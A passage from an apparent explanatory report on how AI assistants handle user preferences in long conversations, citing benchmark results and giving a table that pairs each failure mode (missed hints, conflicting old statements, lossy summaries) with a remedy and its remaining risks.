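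A correct answer can help substantially. On HorizonBench, models did much better when one added sentence stated the user's new preference. But even complete knowledge of a user's preferences may not be enough, as Lu and colleagues found with VitaBench 2.0, where models use simulated apps to order deliveries and book travel. Given a correct profile of the user, Qwen3.5-397B completed 33% of its attempts but succeeded in all four attempts on only 12% of tasks. It did about as well with the full history. Lu and colleagues suggest that the profile lacked exact details such as products and quantities. A question about the user's tastes would not supply those details either.

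### Which remedy fits which failure

The table also lists the remedies from earlier experiments, including the training in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION* and Du and colleagues' method of having the model copy out the evidence before solving the problem.

| Failure | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The preference is in the input, but the model doesn't use it | A reminder | The model may apply preferences where they don't belong |
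| A fact is hard to find or use in a long history | Retrieval, or copying out the evidence first | Both miss hints that don't look relevant to the request |
| Old statements conflict with the current one | A record that code updates | Someone has to decide what counts as a change |
| The model's own earlier work gets in the way | Regular summaries | The summary may drop what matters only later |
| A summary has lost a detail | Notes and a searchable history | The model may not know that it should search |
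| The model doesn't recognize hints as a preference | Training it to keep a written memory | A wrong inference can affect every later answer |
| The model answers before it has all the instructions | Training it to wait or ask | The user may not supply the missing detail |
| The evidence is missing, ambiguous or out of date | Asking the user | Too many questions make the assistant tiresome |
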